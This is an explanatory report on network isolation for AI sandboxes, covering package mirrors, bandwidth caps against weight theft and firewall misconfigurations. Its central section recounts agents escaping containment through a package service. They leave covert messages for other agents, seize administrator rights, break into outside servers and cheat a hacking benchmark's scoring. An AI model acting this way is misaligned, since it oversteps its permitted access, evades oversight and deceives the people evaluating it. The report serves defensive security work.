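A package mirror lets an operator replace an exception for a public site with one for an internal server. The protection depends on how the mirror gets its packages. If it holds a complete copy and updates it on a schedule, a sandbox's request stops at the mirror. A complete copy takes up a lot of storage and is always slightly out of date.

To save space, many mirrors fetch a package from the public store only when a sandbox first requests it. Code in the sandbox can therefore trigger outside requests, and it could send data out in the name of a made-up package, as it could in a name lookup. The mirror also needs its own internet access, and in the July 2026 incident OpenAI's agents got out through the package service.

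Neither kind of mirror makes the packages themselves safe, because it copies harmful ones along with the rest unless somebody screens them.

The same choice applies to web pages. OpenAI's web cache needed outside access to fetch them, whereas a collection of saved pages needs none while the model is using it. But the model can then read only pages saved beforehand, which rules out tasks that require current information or submitting something to a live site.

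Amazon SageMaker's internet-free mode needs no exceptions because SageMaker itself moves data in and out of the container. AWS says the container has no AWS credentials, and that containers in a job spread over several machines can communicate only with one another. Customers can route SageMaker's transfers through their private network and restrict them further there, but the containers still can't reach that network. AWS requires this mode for training jobs and models that use products from its marketplace, which come from outside sellers.

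This mode is much simpler to configure than an allowlist because the customer turns it on with one setting. It suits jobs whose inputs are known in advance. A job that installs a package midway will fail, so the customer has to build every package into the container first. Data can still leave in the job's output, but SageMaker delivers that output to storage the customer chooses.

### Limits on volume

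An operator can also limit how much data leaves, whatever its destination. Model weights are large, so even a generous cap can make stealing them slow. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the cap is *b* bits per second, the transfer takes at least

T = 8*Sr* / *nb* seconds

where *r* is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression and *n* is the number of channels with separate caps. For 2 terabytes of uncompressed weights and one channel capped at 10 megabits per second, this gives 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. The estimate changes considerably with the assumptions:

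| Transfer of 2 terabytes under a 10-megabit cap | Minimum time |
|---|---|
| One channel, no compression | 18.5 days |
| One channel, compressed to a quarter of the size | 4.6 days |
| Ten channels with separate caps, no compression | 1.9 days |
| Ten channels with separate caps, compressed to a quarter | 11 hours |
| One channel, compressed to a hundredth | 4.4 hours |
| One channel at a tenth of the cap, no compression | 185 days |

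The operator can prevent the gain from parallel channels by applying a single cap to all traffic that leaves the cluster. Compression is harder to counter, because the thief can compress the data before it reaches the cap. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models attackers who hide weights in a model's normal output, and finds that compression shortens the theft by several orders of magnitude. A patient thief, as in the last row of the table, might stay well below the cap to avoid attention, though this gives the operator more time to find the intrusion by other means.

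Compression can help the defender too, if the legitimate traffic is mostly text. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's answers to about 3 per cent of their original size by having the model rewrite them more briefly and then compressing the result. An operator whose traffic shrank that much could lower the cap by the same proportion, and the 18.5-day transfer would then take about 20 months. This calculation is optimistic, because rewriting changes the wording that users receive and not all legitimate traffic is text.

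A cap on the total data transferred can end a transfer, whereas a rate cap only slows it until somebody intervenes. Hawk records all traffic in and out of each Kata sandbox and shuts down the virtual machine after about 8 gibibytes, or less on a busy host. Sending out 2 terabytes would take more than 230 of these machines. METR advises task authors to build large datasets into the sandbox beforehand so that legitimate work doesn't reach the limit.

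Neither type of cap protects small secrets. A one-kilobyte credential passes through a 10-megabit connection in under a millisecond, and a model may need very little data to attack an outside computer. Volume limits also have to allow for the copies of the weights that training jobs regularly save. The operator can keep the storage inside the capped boundary so that these saves run at full speed, but must then control where the storage system can send data.

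### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced limits on outbound bandwidth as part of the stricter security it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The limits restricted how fast data could leave the environments that held model weights, and security systems could block traffic when bandwidth use was unusual. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary", and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as experimental. The company expected to lower them over time, until even an attacker who had compromised much of its infrastructure would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. A more immediate benefit was that Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems.

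The February 2026 risk report claims only that bandwidth limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report still listed these limits among ten notable protections. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. These accounts don't give the bandwidth cap, so an outsider can't work out how long a theft would take.

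The 2025 document also suggested that Anthropic might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and described bandwidth limits as preparation for that. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much they would slow its work and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security that such a network would need.

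A model that serves users still has to send its answers out, so some outbound channel will remain. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking how likely it is that the stated model produced each piece of an answer. This check limits how much stolen data an attacker could hide in ordinary output. Anthropic's October update describes a related prototype that runs alongside its live service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights.

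## When a permitted service becomes a route to the internet

In mid-2026, network rules stopped OpenAI's research sandboxes from connecting to the internet directly, but the sandboxes could reach an internal package service that had internet access. Although the block on direct connections held, models in training and testing repeatedly got around it between late May and mid-July by having the package service contact outside sites for them. Some went on to break into Hugging Face.

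### The services that sandboxes could reach

OpenAI ran each training or evaluation job in its own containers and varied the network rules by workload. It intended some jobs to have no internet access or tools, while others could install packages or do limited browsing.

The containers got packages through Artifactory, JFrog software that OpenAI hosted itself. Like the on-demand mirrors described earlier, it fetched packages from public stores and kept copies. Some jobs could also fetch pages through the web cache. In its first disclosure of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the environment for its hacking tests "highly isolated".

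Many jobs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which let them write files as well as download packages. Artifactory also doesn't isolate its users' activity, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two sandboxes with no network connection between them could therefore leave files for each other, much as they could on a shared disk.

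OpenAI had kept its allowlist short partly by using private links to outside services. A short list is easier to review, but reviewers can't tell from its length what the cluster can reach through each entry.

### Outside access in May and June

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The network block made the task impossible, which OpenAI says it had not intended. The agent tried unsuccessfully to reach the files through Artifactory by server-side request forgery, which exploits a weakness in a server to make it send requests on someone else's behalf. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board.

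Agents first succeeded in using Artifactory as a relay to reach an outside host at 18:24 UTC on 26 May. OpenAI's table of events separately lists the first request to an "arbitrary" destination on 4 June, so it isn't clear how freely the agents could choose destinations at first. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also found several instances of disallowed internet access.

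That same evening, agents in an unrelated experiment found another route through the web cache, which not only fetched pages but also passed on requests that wrote data to outside sites. The agents found Hugging Face login tokens that users had accidentally exposed, and at 20:04 they used one to write a file to the platform. By 20:49 they had set up a small proxy application there, and five minutes later they ran a Google search through it. OpenAI has found no link between this episode and the July break-in. A limit on request types, like the one in METR's Hawk proxy, would probably have blocked the writes.

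On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over Artifactory through a flaw in how it renewed access tokens. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks, and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a "network pivot", a stepping stone to other machines. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents went on to run their own code inside Artifactory, and their heavy traffic brought it down late on 4 July.

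### The rebuilt service

The outage set off another alert on 5 July. This time responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. They took the service offline and had a rebuilt copy running at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than six hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

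At 00:06 on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents used it to reach a public bug tracker. Later that day, they built a new message board out of directory names. METR found that the agents could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so removing the shared credential had not isolated them from each other.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines containing their sandboxes. One then tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, and the agent reached the internet through Artifactory instead.

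Between 11 and 13 July, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers. According to METR, they did this mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scoring worked so that they could cheat on tasks they had judged impossible.

The activity ended after an alert at 12:03 on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory's identities in OpenAI's own cloud. This was a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that agents read 956 stored secrets in the five and a half hours between, including sensor credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the benchmark completely, initially denied all outbound access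 to workloads in this environment, and connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

### How two permitted connections combine

The reachability formula from earlier explains why a working block left the sandboxes connected. Each sandbox had a direct route, which allowed no outside destinations, and a route through the package service. Let *C* be the set of destinations that the service will contact for a sandbox, and *S* the set that the network lets the service contact. Both limits apply in series, so the sandbox can reach only what appears in both sets:

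R<sub>service</sub> = C ∩ S

Artifactory's software determined *C*, which should have contained only package stores. A request-forgery flaw can enlarge *C* to cover every destination, which gives the sandbox all of the service's access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that Artifactory had internet access "for the limited purpose of downloading and installing packages". But agents used Artifactory to reach a bug tracker, so the network evidently did not restrict the service to that purpose.

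| State of the package service | *C*: what it will contact for a sandbox | *S*: what the network lets it contact | What the sandbox can reach outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | Package stores | The internet | Package stores |
| With a request-forgery flaw | Anything | The internet | The internet |
| Same flaw, but with its own strict allowlist | Anything | Package stores | Package stores |
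| Same flaw, but with no outside access | Anything | Nothing | Nothing |

An operator can't predict which flaws will enlarge *C*, but can limit *S* with an ordinary firewall rule. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly writes that the escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure "with broader access than it needed".

A strict allowlist for the service would still have had weak points. Artifactory's cache had a section for GitHub, where anyone can publish, and it held July's main message board. A permitted site may also relay requests to other sites, and the agents repeatedly used such relays. In May, they built their own relay on Hugging Face. In July, they passed requests through a public web-testing service and a screenshot service, then took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, which gave them a whole computer outside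 OpenAI's network. OpenAI told METR that the outside computer was useful to the agents because the requests they could make through Artifactory were too limited.

OpenAI's first account differs slightly from the August account. It describes the models moving through the research environment until they reached "a node with Internet access", which suggests they had to find a connected machine. According to the August account, the machine they were supposed to use for packages was already connected.

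The same arrangement exists outside AI testing. GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, points out that it occurs in any workload that runs code behind an outbound allowlist, including workloads on the machines that automatically build and test a company's code.

### What the block could and couldn't do

The refused connection on 9 July is the best evidence that the block worked. The agent had full control of its virtual machine and still could not open a direct connection, so OpenAI must have been enforcing the rule somewhere the agent didn't control. The block also forced outside traffic through a few services, so OpenAI could later close the main route by removing one of them.

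The sandbox was allowed to contact Artifactory, and Artifactory was allowed to contact the internet. Neither connection broke a rule, and a packet filter couldn't evaluate the two together. A filter at the edge of the network would have recorded Artifactory as the source of the outside request. To find out which job had caused it, somebody would have had to match the filter's log with Artifactory's, and the shared credential would have made that harder.

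The block also gave some models a reason to look for another way out. The spreadsheet task of 8 May, for example, needed files that the network rules blocked. OpenAI later found that the models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing, and that training sometimes rewarded this probing. An operator who closes a network should therefore also remove or repair the tasks that can't work without it. That alone would not have prevented the July incident, because many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible for reasons unrelated to the network. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board.

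### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to close the route before agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server, early on 11 July.

| Signal | Timing | OpenAI's response | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team observes the message board and disallowed internet access | About six weeks before | The incident leaders of early July were unaware of the board | Cut off Artifactory's own internet access |
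| Port-sweep alert | Two weeks before | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop | Stop the run and isolate Artifactory |
| Outage and evidence of administrator-level control | Five days before | Rebuild the service, fix known flaws and resume tests two days later | Keep the new copy offline until it had an allowlist of its own |
| Artifactory contacts a bug tracker | Three days before | No alert in OpenAI's timeline | Block or flag any destination other than a package store |
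| A direct connection attempt fails | Two days before | No alert in OpenAI's timeline | Investigate why a sandbox was trying to get out |

The alert of 27 June was probably the best opportunity, because the responders had already worked out most of what was happening. OpenAI says the leaders handling the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents. Its own responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but that information didn't reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

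The on-call staff had a partial excuse, because a hacking test is supposed to produce port sweeps and attempted break-ins, and an alert about either could easily look like the test working normally. But this sweep was in the research environment, and the responders knew that agents were using a shared service to move through it. OpenAI has been inconsistent about how clear the warnings were. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary it published the same day says they "should have".

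The delay may also have made the models harder to contain. The research model behind most of the July activity trained during the weeks when the message board and the route through Artifactory were available. OpenAI found that the model's training rewarded some uses of unintended infrastructure, and that this kind of probing became more common over one of the runs that produced the model. An open route during training can therefore affect a model's behavior even after someone closes the route.

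METR and Redwood Research made no findings on whether OpenAI should have detected the activity sooner, because the agreed scope of their inquiry excluded safeguards and the company's response. But METR did analyse a 20 July copy of the part of Artifactory's cache that held the main message board. It contained about 20 million files and directories, of which roughly 1.2 million belonged to messages and files that agents had exchanged. From an initial inspection of a sample, METR judged that less than 5 per cent of the rest looked like ordinary use of a package service. A routine check of the stored files would probably have revealed the misuse, even to someone who knew nothing about the flaws that made it possible.

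OpenAI also had systems for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring techniques knowing what had happened.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory, then removed the service from that environment. This closed the main route and removed the message board. The company also deleted the private links between the containers and the web cache.

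It now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. This addresses a real weakness, since agents had broken out of ordinary containers, but it would not have prevented the first escape through the rebuilt service. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, a day before any of them gained control of the surrounding virtual machine, so they did not need to break out of the sandbox to use Artifactory. According to The Stack, a technology news site, an OpenAI engineer had favoured small virtual machines over containers for sandboxing in a public talk on 1 July.

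High-risk jobs also get two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. The July route would still have been open if both layers had permitted Artifactory. The more relevant change is that OpenAI now forbids these jobs "direct or transitive" internet access, so the rule also covers whatever the permitted services can reach. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that remain.

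Another change prevents jobs and compromised services from altering their own network boundary. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud. Load balancers distribute incoming traffic among machines, and these could have exposed part of the internal environment to the internet. An outbound allowlist offers little protection if a job can obtain the rights to create a connection that bypasses it. OpenAI has also added automated probes and decoy tripwires to test the controls and catch attempts to get around them.

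High-risk jobs may still get web content indirectly, through a service that supplies saved content when a particular workflow needs it. OpenAI can also approve live fetching for other research jobs case by case. The service is now in much the same position as Artifactory was, so its own internet access matters just as much.

These changes delayed model training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many jobs involving its Astra models could not resume until engineers moved them to the stricter environment. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

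Repairing the package software would have taken much less work, but the events of July weaken the case for relying on fast repairs. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that speed of repair is now the leading factor in security, and praises OpenAI for running a fully patched system within two days of the first security event. However, OpenAI rebuilt the service in less than six hours, and agents found another way through it two days later. New flaws also kept appearing. JFrog's *Security Advisories* list another request-forgery weakness on 25 August and a potential route to administrator access on 28 August. Both affected early versions of the 7.161 release, which JFrog had told customers to use for the July fixes. JFrog's other conclusion, that operators should assume agents will find and use any resource within reach, is better supported.

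### Whether the test needed the service

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that giving the agents a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". He said they should instead have sent package requests to people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put the files in a read-only location. The agents could not have used that location as a relay, because it would not fetch anything for them, or as a message board, because they could not write to it.

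Handling the requests would be harder. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, far too many for people to review each package. An automated reviewer would be faster, but an agent could try to mislead it, and the request could carry data. Preparing a large stock of packages before the test avoids both problems, but a model might fail a task because a tool was missing, which would make its hacking ability look lower than it is.

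Keirstead also suggested a data diode, a device that physically lets data through in only one direction. A diode is hard to use with an agent whose model runs on separate servers, because commands have to go in and results have to come out. The model and the harness would both have to run behind the diode.

The technical report describes alerts on 27 June and 5 July, which contradicts Keirstead's further complaint that OpenAI appeared not to be monitoring the environment at all. Keirstead's objection to the package service is better supported, since OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research containers soon after discovering the incident and has resumed some workloads without it.

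## How a network meant to be closed ends up open

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through a permitted service, although the block on direct connections worked. Many networks have a simpler fault, in which the block is missing or covers only some of the machines. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that makes a system behave differently from what its operators intend, even when no one attacks it.

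### Defaults that allow outbound traffic

Most platforms leave outbound traffic open until an operator closes it.

| Platform | Default for outbound traffic | How an operator closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes pod | Can connect to anything | Add a default-deny policy to each namespace and run a plugin that enforces it |
| New Amazon security group | Allows everything | Delete the rule that allows it |
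| Amazon SageMaker container | Has internet access | Turn on isolation mode |
| Google Cloud firewall | Allows everything | Add a "deny" rule, which overrides the built-in one |
| Azure network from before April 2026 | Gives machines a hidden public address | Make the subnet private, then stop and release its machines |
| Newer Azure network | Has no automatic route to the internet | Keep it that way, or filter any route that somebody adds |

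On Amazon's and Google's clouds, a virtual machine also needs a public address or an address-translating gateway to reach the internet. This gives some protection, but an operator can easily lose it. Amazon's default network, for example, automatically assigns public addresses to new machines.

Azure used to give a hidden public address, owned by Microsoft, to any virtual machine whose owner hadn't set up another way to reach the internet. It no longer does this by default in new networks, according to *Private subnets by default in Azure Virtual Networks* (aimeelittleton, 2026), a post on Microsoft's networking blog. Existing networks still work the old way, even for machines added later. As of April, so did new networks created with Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from text files. Two engineers at the same company could therefore create what looked like the same network,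 but only one of the networks would give its machines the hidden address.

An administrator can mark an older subnet as private, but the machines already running there keep their hidden addresses. Microsoft says that removing those addresses also requires stopping the machines and releasing the hardware they run on.

Azure's new default removes a route to the internet, but its standard firewall rules still allow outbound traffic. Machines need updates, so an operator will often attach a gateway to the subnet, and Azure then sends all of the subnet's outbound traffic through it without further configuration. Unless somebody has written a "deny" rule, every machine in the subnet can reach the internet again.

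### Rules that select the wrong machines

Suppose a hacking test runs in a Kubernetes namespace called "evals" with two pods. The model works in the agent pod, labelled `role: sandbox`, and tries to break into a practice website in the target pod, labelled `role: target`. An administrator writes this policy to keep both offline:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
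  name: deny-all-egress
  namespace: evals
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      role: sandbox
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

The file selects only the agent. No policy selects the target, so the target can still connect to anything. The file appears to block all connections because its name suggests a complete block and it lists no permitted destinations.

The test also needs a policy that lets the agent contact the target. If the agent breaks in, as the task requires, it can use the target as an indirect route to the internet.

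An empty selector corrects the mistake, because it matches every pod in the namespace:

```yaml
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Egress
```

| Pod | Outbound access under the first policy | Outbound access after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (`role: sandbox`) | The target only | The target only |
| Target (`role: target`) | Anything | Nothing |
| A pod that somebody adds later with a misspelled label | Anything | Nothing |

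The last row is a good reason to prefer the empty selector. With an empty selector, a typo leaves a pod with too little access, and its owner will find out when the job fails.

A selector can also match too many pods. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) examined 287 open-source applications for Kubernetes and found 57 label collisions, in which separate components share a label. An outbound exception for one component would then also apply to the other. The application developers who responded to the findings rated label collisions the most serious type of error.

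Conventional firewalls have a similar problem with destinations. Administrators often allow outbound traffic to "Any", by which they mean the internet. But "Any" also includes the company's own networks, so such a rule often lets the company's public web servers connect freely to internal machines, according to Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*. A rule can also allow too much because it leaves something out. On Cisco's PIX firewalls, a rule with no port number applied to every port, according to Wool (2009), in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited*.

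### Policies that nothing enforces

Flannel, a widely used network plugin for Kubernetes, doesn't enforce network policies. It was the default on Virtuozzo's cloud platform for clusters running Kubernetes 1.29 or earlier, according to the company's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*. An administrator could apply the corrected policy above to one of those clusters, see it in the list of active policies, and still have two pods with full internet access.

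Some policies have no effect because nobody turned them on. Developers often distribute Kubernetes applications as Helm charts, templates that set up all of an application's parts at once. A chart can include network policies that stay off until the user enables them. When Bufalino and colleagues enabled the policies in all 101 charts that had any, 18 charts still left misconfigured ports reachable from elsewhere in the cluster. In some cases the policies were strict but applied to pods that used the host's network, where the policies had no effect.

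Standard checklists may not catch this. The Kubernetes benchmark from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit that publishes security standards, has 30 recommendations for securing the cluster's API server and only two about network policies. The two are to use a network plugin that supports policies and to define policies in every namespace. A namespace whose only policy restricts inbound traffic could pass both while its outbound traffic is unrestricted.

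### Rules that arrive after the machine starts

According to the Kubernetes documentation, programs can run unprotected for a brief period before a plugin has processed a new network policy. With some plugins, a program that contacts an outside server as soon as it starts could keep that connection after the policy takes effect.

A platform that creates a namespace, its policy and its pods together for each test could run into this gap every time. Operators can avoid most of the risk by adding the default-deny policy well before the first pod. This doesn't help if the policy depends on a label that somebody attaches to a pod later.

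The equivalent gap on Azure can last much longer, because machines in a newly private subnet could keep their hidden addresses for months if nobody stops them.

### A second way out

A Kubernetes pod can bypass its network policies by using its host's network directly. Adding `hostNetwork: true` to the target's configuration would put it back online on most clusters, even with the corrected policy. Bufalino and colleagues found this setting in only about 3 per cent of applications, but in nine of the ten applications with the most errors.

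Developers use host networking to collect measurements from the machine or to speed up transfers. The study gives machine learning as an example of a workload that needs the speed, so the setting may be more common on AI clusters than in this sample.

IPv6 can open another route. On Linux, the firewall tool iptables filters only IPv4 traffic, and administrators have to write IPv6 rules with a companion tool. If a cloud network later gives its machines IPv6 addresses, even a complete set of IPv4 rules won't restrict the new traffic. Many programs try IPv6 first when a site supports both, so they would use the unfiltered route without anyone choosing it.

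Extra network cards cause trouble for both hosts and firewalls. Azure's default outbound access could give a virtual machine with several cards a different public address for each. On a firewall, each extra card adds pairs of networks between which the rules have to control traffic. A firewall with *i* cards has *i*(*i* − 1)/2 pairs, so two cards make one pair and four make six. Administrators tend to write rules as if there were only an inside and an outside, but more than 86 per cent of the firewalls in Wool's 2004 study had at least three cards.

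### Exceptions that outlast their purpose

An engineer may open a network for an hour to install a driver or debug a stalled job. Once that is done, nobody has a practical reason to close it. Firewall rules usually don't expire unless somebody sets an end date, so a temporary exception can last as long as the rule set.

Microsoft lets Azure customers opt out of private subnets if their systems aren't ready for the change, which implies that they will be ready eventually. But the opt-out is an on-off setting that stays in place until somebody changes it.

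Forgotten exceptions are hard to count because a rule set lists what each rule allows but seldom why someone added it. It is easier to see where administrators blocked individual problems as they came up but left a broad rule in place. Wool looked for firewalls that allowed traffic on more than 2,000 ports, and attributed most of them to a rule that opens every port, preceded by a few "deny" rules.

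### Drift and copied templates

Configuration drift occurs when a running system gradually departs from its intended settings. The same mismatch can arise when the intended settings change but the system doesn't. In 2000, Check Point released version 4.1 of its firewall with safer defaults, which should have prevented up to five of the 12 errors that Wool counted. The average number of errors fell only from 9.6 to 7.2, most likely because the new defaults applied only to new policies. Anyone who upgraded an existing rule set would have kept its old, insecure settings. Microsoft's change to Azure also leaves existing networks unchanged.

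Templates spread one person's settings to many networks. The applications that Bufalino and colleagues examined came from six organisations, and the number of errors varied with the templates' purpose:

| Purpose of the templates | Organisations | Applications with at least one error | Errors per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| For others to reuse | Bitnami, Banzai Cloud | 209 of 209 | 2.3 |
| For production use of the organisation's own software | Cloud Native Computing Foundation, Prometheus Community | 32 of 35 | 3.1 |
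| For internal use | Wikimedia, European Environment Agency | 18 of 46 | 0.7 |

These averages come from the study's table of results. The study's text gives higher averages, and the table's rows add up to 290 applications instead of 287, but the internal templates have far better averages either way. People who publish templates want them to work for as many users as possible, so they include optional features and leave restrictions off. An organisation that writes a template for its own cluster knows which connections the cluster needs.

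### Two organisations with different assumptions

The developers who wrote several shared templates told Bufalino and colleagues that users should write their own network policies because their needs differ. One suggested that security-conscious users start by allowing nothing, then add exceptions based on real traffic.

Organisations that used other people's templates assumed the list of ports in a template was accurate and generated network policies from it, though the people who wrote the templates said they had never intended the list for that purpose. The study found 188 cases where an open port was missing from the list and 67 where a listed port wasn't in use. A policy based on such a list would block some traffic that the application needs and allow some that it doesn't.

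Neither assumption is unreasonable, but together they leave nobody responsible for closing the network. This kind of misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for Anthropic, led to the July 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real systems.

### How common these errors are

The best-known numbers come from a 2004 study by Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, who audited 37 rule sets from companies' Check Point firewalls, collected in 2000 and 2001. Nine of the 12 types of error he checked for appeared in more than half of the firewalls, and only one firewall had just a single error.

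The follow-up, published as *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010), covered 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, from both Check Point and Cisco firewalls. It checked for 36 types of error, nine of them in outbound traffic. Wool judged the outbound results to be worse than the inbound ones:

| Setting | Share of the 84 firewalls |
|---|---|
| More than 256 addresses can send email directly to the outside | Over 80% |
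| Outbound peer-to-peer file sharing allowed | Over 60% |
| At least one rule allows any service to any destination | Over 60% |
| Windows file-sharing services allowed in from outside | 42% |

More complicated rule sets had more errors. For a Check Point firewall, Wool measured complexity as

FC = (rules × network cards) + objects

where the objects are the named machines and groups of addresses that the rules refer to. The number of error types present, out of 36, was then roughly

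errors ≈ 8 log<sub>10</sub>(FC) − 10

The median Check Point values were 79 rules, four network cards and 572 objects. A firewall with those values would have a complexity of 888 and about 14 errors, and one ten times as complex would have about eight more. Wool recommends giving a new subnet its own small firewall instead of adding it to a large one. This supports keeping an AI company's sandbox rules separate from its rules for offices and storage. However, the correlation between complexity and errors doesn't prove that splitting a rule set reduces errors, because complex firewalls also tend to be older and to have had more administrators.

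Both samples probably overstate the problem. The companies had paid for an audit or bought auditing software, so many may already have suspected that their firewalls were poorly configured. Wool, who cofounded the business that sold the software, judged the rules against general guidelines without knowing what each company intended. An office may allow broad outbound access on purpose, so the outbound results are weak evidence about a cluster that its operators mean to keep closed.

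More recently, Bufalino and colleagues installed each application in an empty test cluster, mostly with its default settings, and compared its configuration with the ports it actually opened. They found 634 errors, affecting 90 per cent of the applications. These totals exclude false alarms that developers pointed out, which made up about 8 per cent of the initial findings.

Of the 287 applications, 241 (84 per cent) had no active network policy, so their pods can connect to anything unless somebody adds one. This is the study's most relevant result for outbound traffic, since most of the other errors concern traffic inside a cluster. However, the study tested templates, and an operator may well close the network by other means, so 84 per cent is the share of applications that depend on someone else to close it. Neither Wool nor Bufalino and colleagues measured how often AI training or evaluation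 clusters are open by mistake.

### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. Its main developer, Anyscale, designed it to run whatever code a user sends, and until late 2025 it had no built-in way to check users' identities. Anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard, the web page for managing jobs, could run programs on the cluster. Ray's official guidance, *Security*, makes developers and platform providers responsible for isolating the cluster from the outside.

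In 2023, security researchers reported the missing check as one of five vulnerabilities in Ray. Anyscale fixed or was fixing the other four, but denied in *Update on Ray CVEs* (Anyscale, 2023) that this one was a vulnerability "or even a bug". It argued that running arbitrary code is Ray's main purpose and that the security boundary lies outside the cluster. It also worried that a login would give users a false sense of security, though it agreed to add one eventually. Bishop Fox, one of the companies that reported the problem, also advised users to put Ray on isolated networks, but disagreed with Anyscale about whether Ray should protect those who didn't.

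Anyscale's position is weaker because the instructions for installing Ray didn't follow it. According to Oligo Security, which investigated the attacks, many ready-made templates set the dashboard to accept connections from any network the machine was on, and Ray's official Kubernetes guide encouraged the same setting. Anyone who copied that setting onto a machine with a public address could put the dashboard online by accident. *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), is still marked as disputed, and Oligo says many security scanners ignore disputed entries.

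In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of Ray clusters in a campaign it named ShadowRay, whose first signs dated from September 2023. That same month, Censys counted 315 affected hosts worldwide (*Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022*, 2024). In *ShadowRay 2.0*, written for Oligo, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a second campaign and put the number of exposed servers at more than 230,000. Some of those servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the rest as vulnerable or compromised.

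In both campaigns, the attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The compromised clusters in the first campaign also exposed passwords and access keys for databases, cloud accounts and AI services.

The attackers came in through an inbound connection, which an outbound policy doesn't restrict. Default-deny outbound rules would have disrupted much of what they did next:

| Attackers' activity | Likely effect of a default-deny outbound policy |
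|---|---|
| Send a job to an exposed dashboard | None, because the connection starts outside |
| Have the server contact an outside address to confirm that the job ran | Blocks it, unless the signal is a name lookup that the cluster's name server passes on |
| Download mining software from GitLab or GitHub | Blocks it only if the allowlist excludes or restricts those sites |
| Open a remote command session to the attackers' own server | Blocks it |
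| Connect to a mining pool, which coordinates the work and pays for it | Blocks it |
| Read a job's output and error messages on the dashboard | None, because the data leaves as a reply to an inbound connection |
| Run the software on the cluster's other machines | None, if the policy applies only at the gateway |

Downloads from code-hosting sites are the hardest to block because many AI jobs need those sites. The attackers moved to GitHub within days of GitLab removing their account on 5 November 2025. They only needed downloads, so a proxy that allows downloads and blocks uploads, like METR's Hawk proxy, wouldn't have stopped them. A rule that allowed access only to the company's own section of the site would have stopped them. The mining traffic was encrypted and used port 443, so it could have passed through any firewall that left that port open to all destinations.

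An outbound policy would have done little to protect the passwords and keys. An attacker could print them in a job's output, read them on the dashboard and use them from another computer.

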